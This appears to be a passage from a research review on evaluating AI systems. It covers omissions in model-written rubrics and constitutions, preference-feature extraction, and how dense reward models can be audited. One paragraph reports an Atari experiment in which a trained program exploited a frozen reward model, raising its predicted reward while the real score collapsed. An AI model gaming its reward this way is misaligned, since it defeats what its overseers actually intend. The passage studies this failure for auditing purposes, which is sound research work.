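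Researchers who study rubrics usually measure omissions by comparing a model's rubric with one that people have written. *RubricRAG* (2026) uses a measure of this kind. Suppose that the human rubric has $m$ criteria $c_i$, the model's rubric has criteria $\hat{c}_j$, and $s$ measures how similar two criteria are. The share that the model missed is then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j s(c_i, \hat{c}_j) < \tau\right]$$

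The bracket counts 1 if no criterion in the model's rubric is at least $\tau$ similar to $c_i$, and 0 otherwise.

In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method recovered only 53.8 percent of the criteria in human rubrics, even though it started from broad criteria that people had chosen. In one example, a user asked for code that would handle all cases, which was impossible. The human rubric checked whether the task was feasible, while the model's rubric checked for features of the code, so it penalised a correct refusal and rewarded a made-up solution. An auditor reading only the model's rubric would have seen reasonable requirements for code. In a similar example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a missing criterion lets a factual error go unchecked.

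Poor rubrics can make judgements much less accurate. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved the accuracy of judgements by an average of 27 percent. In another study it covers, simple model-written rubrics lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, from 55.6 percent with no rubric to 42.9 percent. Both bad criteria and missing ones may have contributed to these losses.

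Comparing a model's criteria with a human-written rubric can't reveal a criterion missing from both. Suppose a person has four goals, and she and the model both write down the same three. The model would be scored as having missed nothing, even though it missed the fourth. This comparison is especially bad at finding goals that both people and models struggle to put into words, so finding few missed goals this way would be poor evidence against expressibility bias.

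*Rubricon* (2026) offers a way to check a rubric without starting from a second list. A language model writes a deliberately weak answer that satisfies the current rubric. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric then points out the answer's faults, and another step turns the valid ones into new criteria. The instructions for this step include a warning that some faults may be specific to that weak answer. The reviewer judges the answer itself, so the rubric doesn't limit which faults the reviewer can raise.

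The new criteria must be specific and have yes-or-no answers, so an objection that a paragraph "feels wrong" would probably be lost. But the idea could work without turning objections into criteria. A baker's assistant could make batches of dough that meet every written criterion and offer them to the baker. If she consistently rejects them, the list is probably missing something, even if she can't explain what.

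A good executor can also hide omissions in a constitution. Clifford and colleagues point out that a language model acting as judge may add missing criteria from its own background preferences. The system then makes sensible decisions, and people credit the constitution for them. The omissions may appear only when someone gives the same text to a simpler executor.

Accurate prediction doesn't show that a list is complete, either. Clifford and colleagues compared constitutions that two models had written from the same data. The constitutions reproduced 65.7 and 66.0 percent of people's choices on new examples, but their contents differed considerably. Among the first ten principles, one list included understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships, while the other included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about money. Someone who read only one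 list would have had no reason to suspect what was on the other.

Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the Arena voters' dislike of refusals, which Movva and colleagues found with WIMHF. That preference takes only a few words to state, so missing it isn't a sign of expressibility bias. WIMHF does better partly because it finds patterns in the answers before asking a language model to name them.

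WIMHF has a filter that could cause expressibility bias. A second language model uses each feature's description to judge which answer in a new pair has more of the feature. If these judgements don't match the feature's values significantly better than chance, the researchers drop the feature. This removes misleading descriptions, but it could also remove a real pattern that no short description captures. An auditor might learn more if the researchers kept such features and showed examples in place of descriptions.

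Across the seven datasets, WIMHF's features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a dense reward model. The features therefore captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance, but this comparison doesn't identify what they missed.

### Auditing a dense reward model

A dense reward model has some advantages over a written list. It gives every answer a definite score, so no separate executor has to interpret it, and an auditor can learn how it ranks two answers by running it. Leike and colleagues describe this kind of testing in nine Atari games, where researchers compared learned rewards with the games' real scores without having to understand the neural network. The two matched well in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

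Testing can miss situations that nobody thought to include. In another Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues describe, researchers trained a program to maximise the score from a reward model that was no longer being updated. The program learned to exploit the model's errors, so the predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed. A reward model can therefore pass tests on ordinary play and still fail on the strange play that results from training on it. A readable criterion sometimes makes such failures easier to foresee. For example, anyone who reads that a system rewards long answers can guess that it will lead to padding.

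Auditors can also combine the two approaches, since WIMHF and the explainer from He et al. both produce written descriptions of what dense models learn. Auditors can use these descriptions to choose which cases to test, then edit those cases to see whether the scores change as described. They can then correct a harmful tendency without replacing the dense model with a list of principles.

Written criteria and dense reward models learned from the same data can't capture preferences that the data doesn't reveal. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, or both take a traditional one, people's choices can't show which view they prefer. Movva and colleagues found that the preferences a dataset can reveal depend heavily on how researchers produce the answers. In the PRISM dataset, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In Community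 Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in subject matter and values. People received the same instructions in both datasets.

A list of such differences is useful even before anyone votes, because a designer who cares about secular and traditional values can check whether the answers differ on them. If they don't, she can collect pairs that do. This works only for differences that she can think of and that can appear in the answers.
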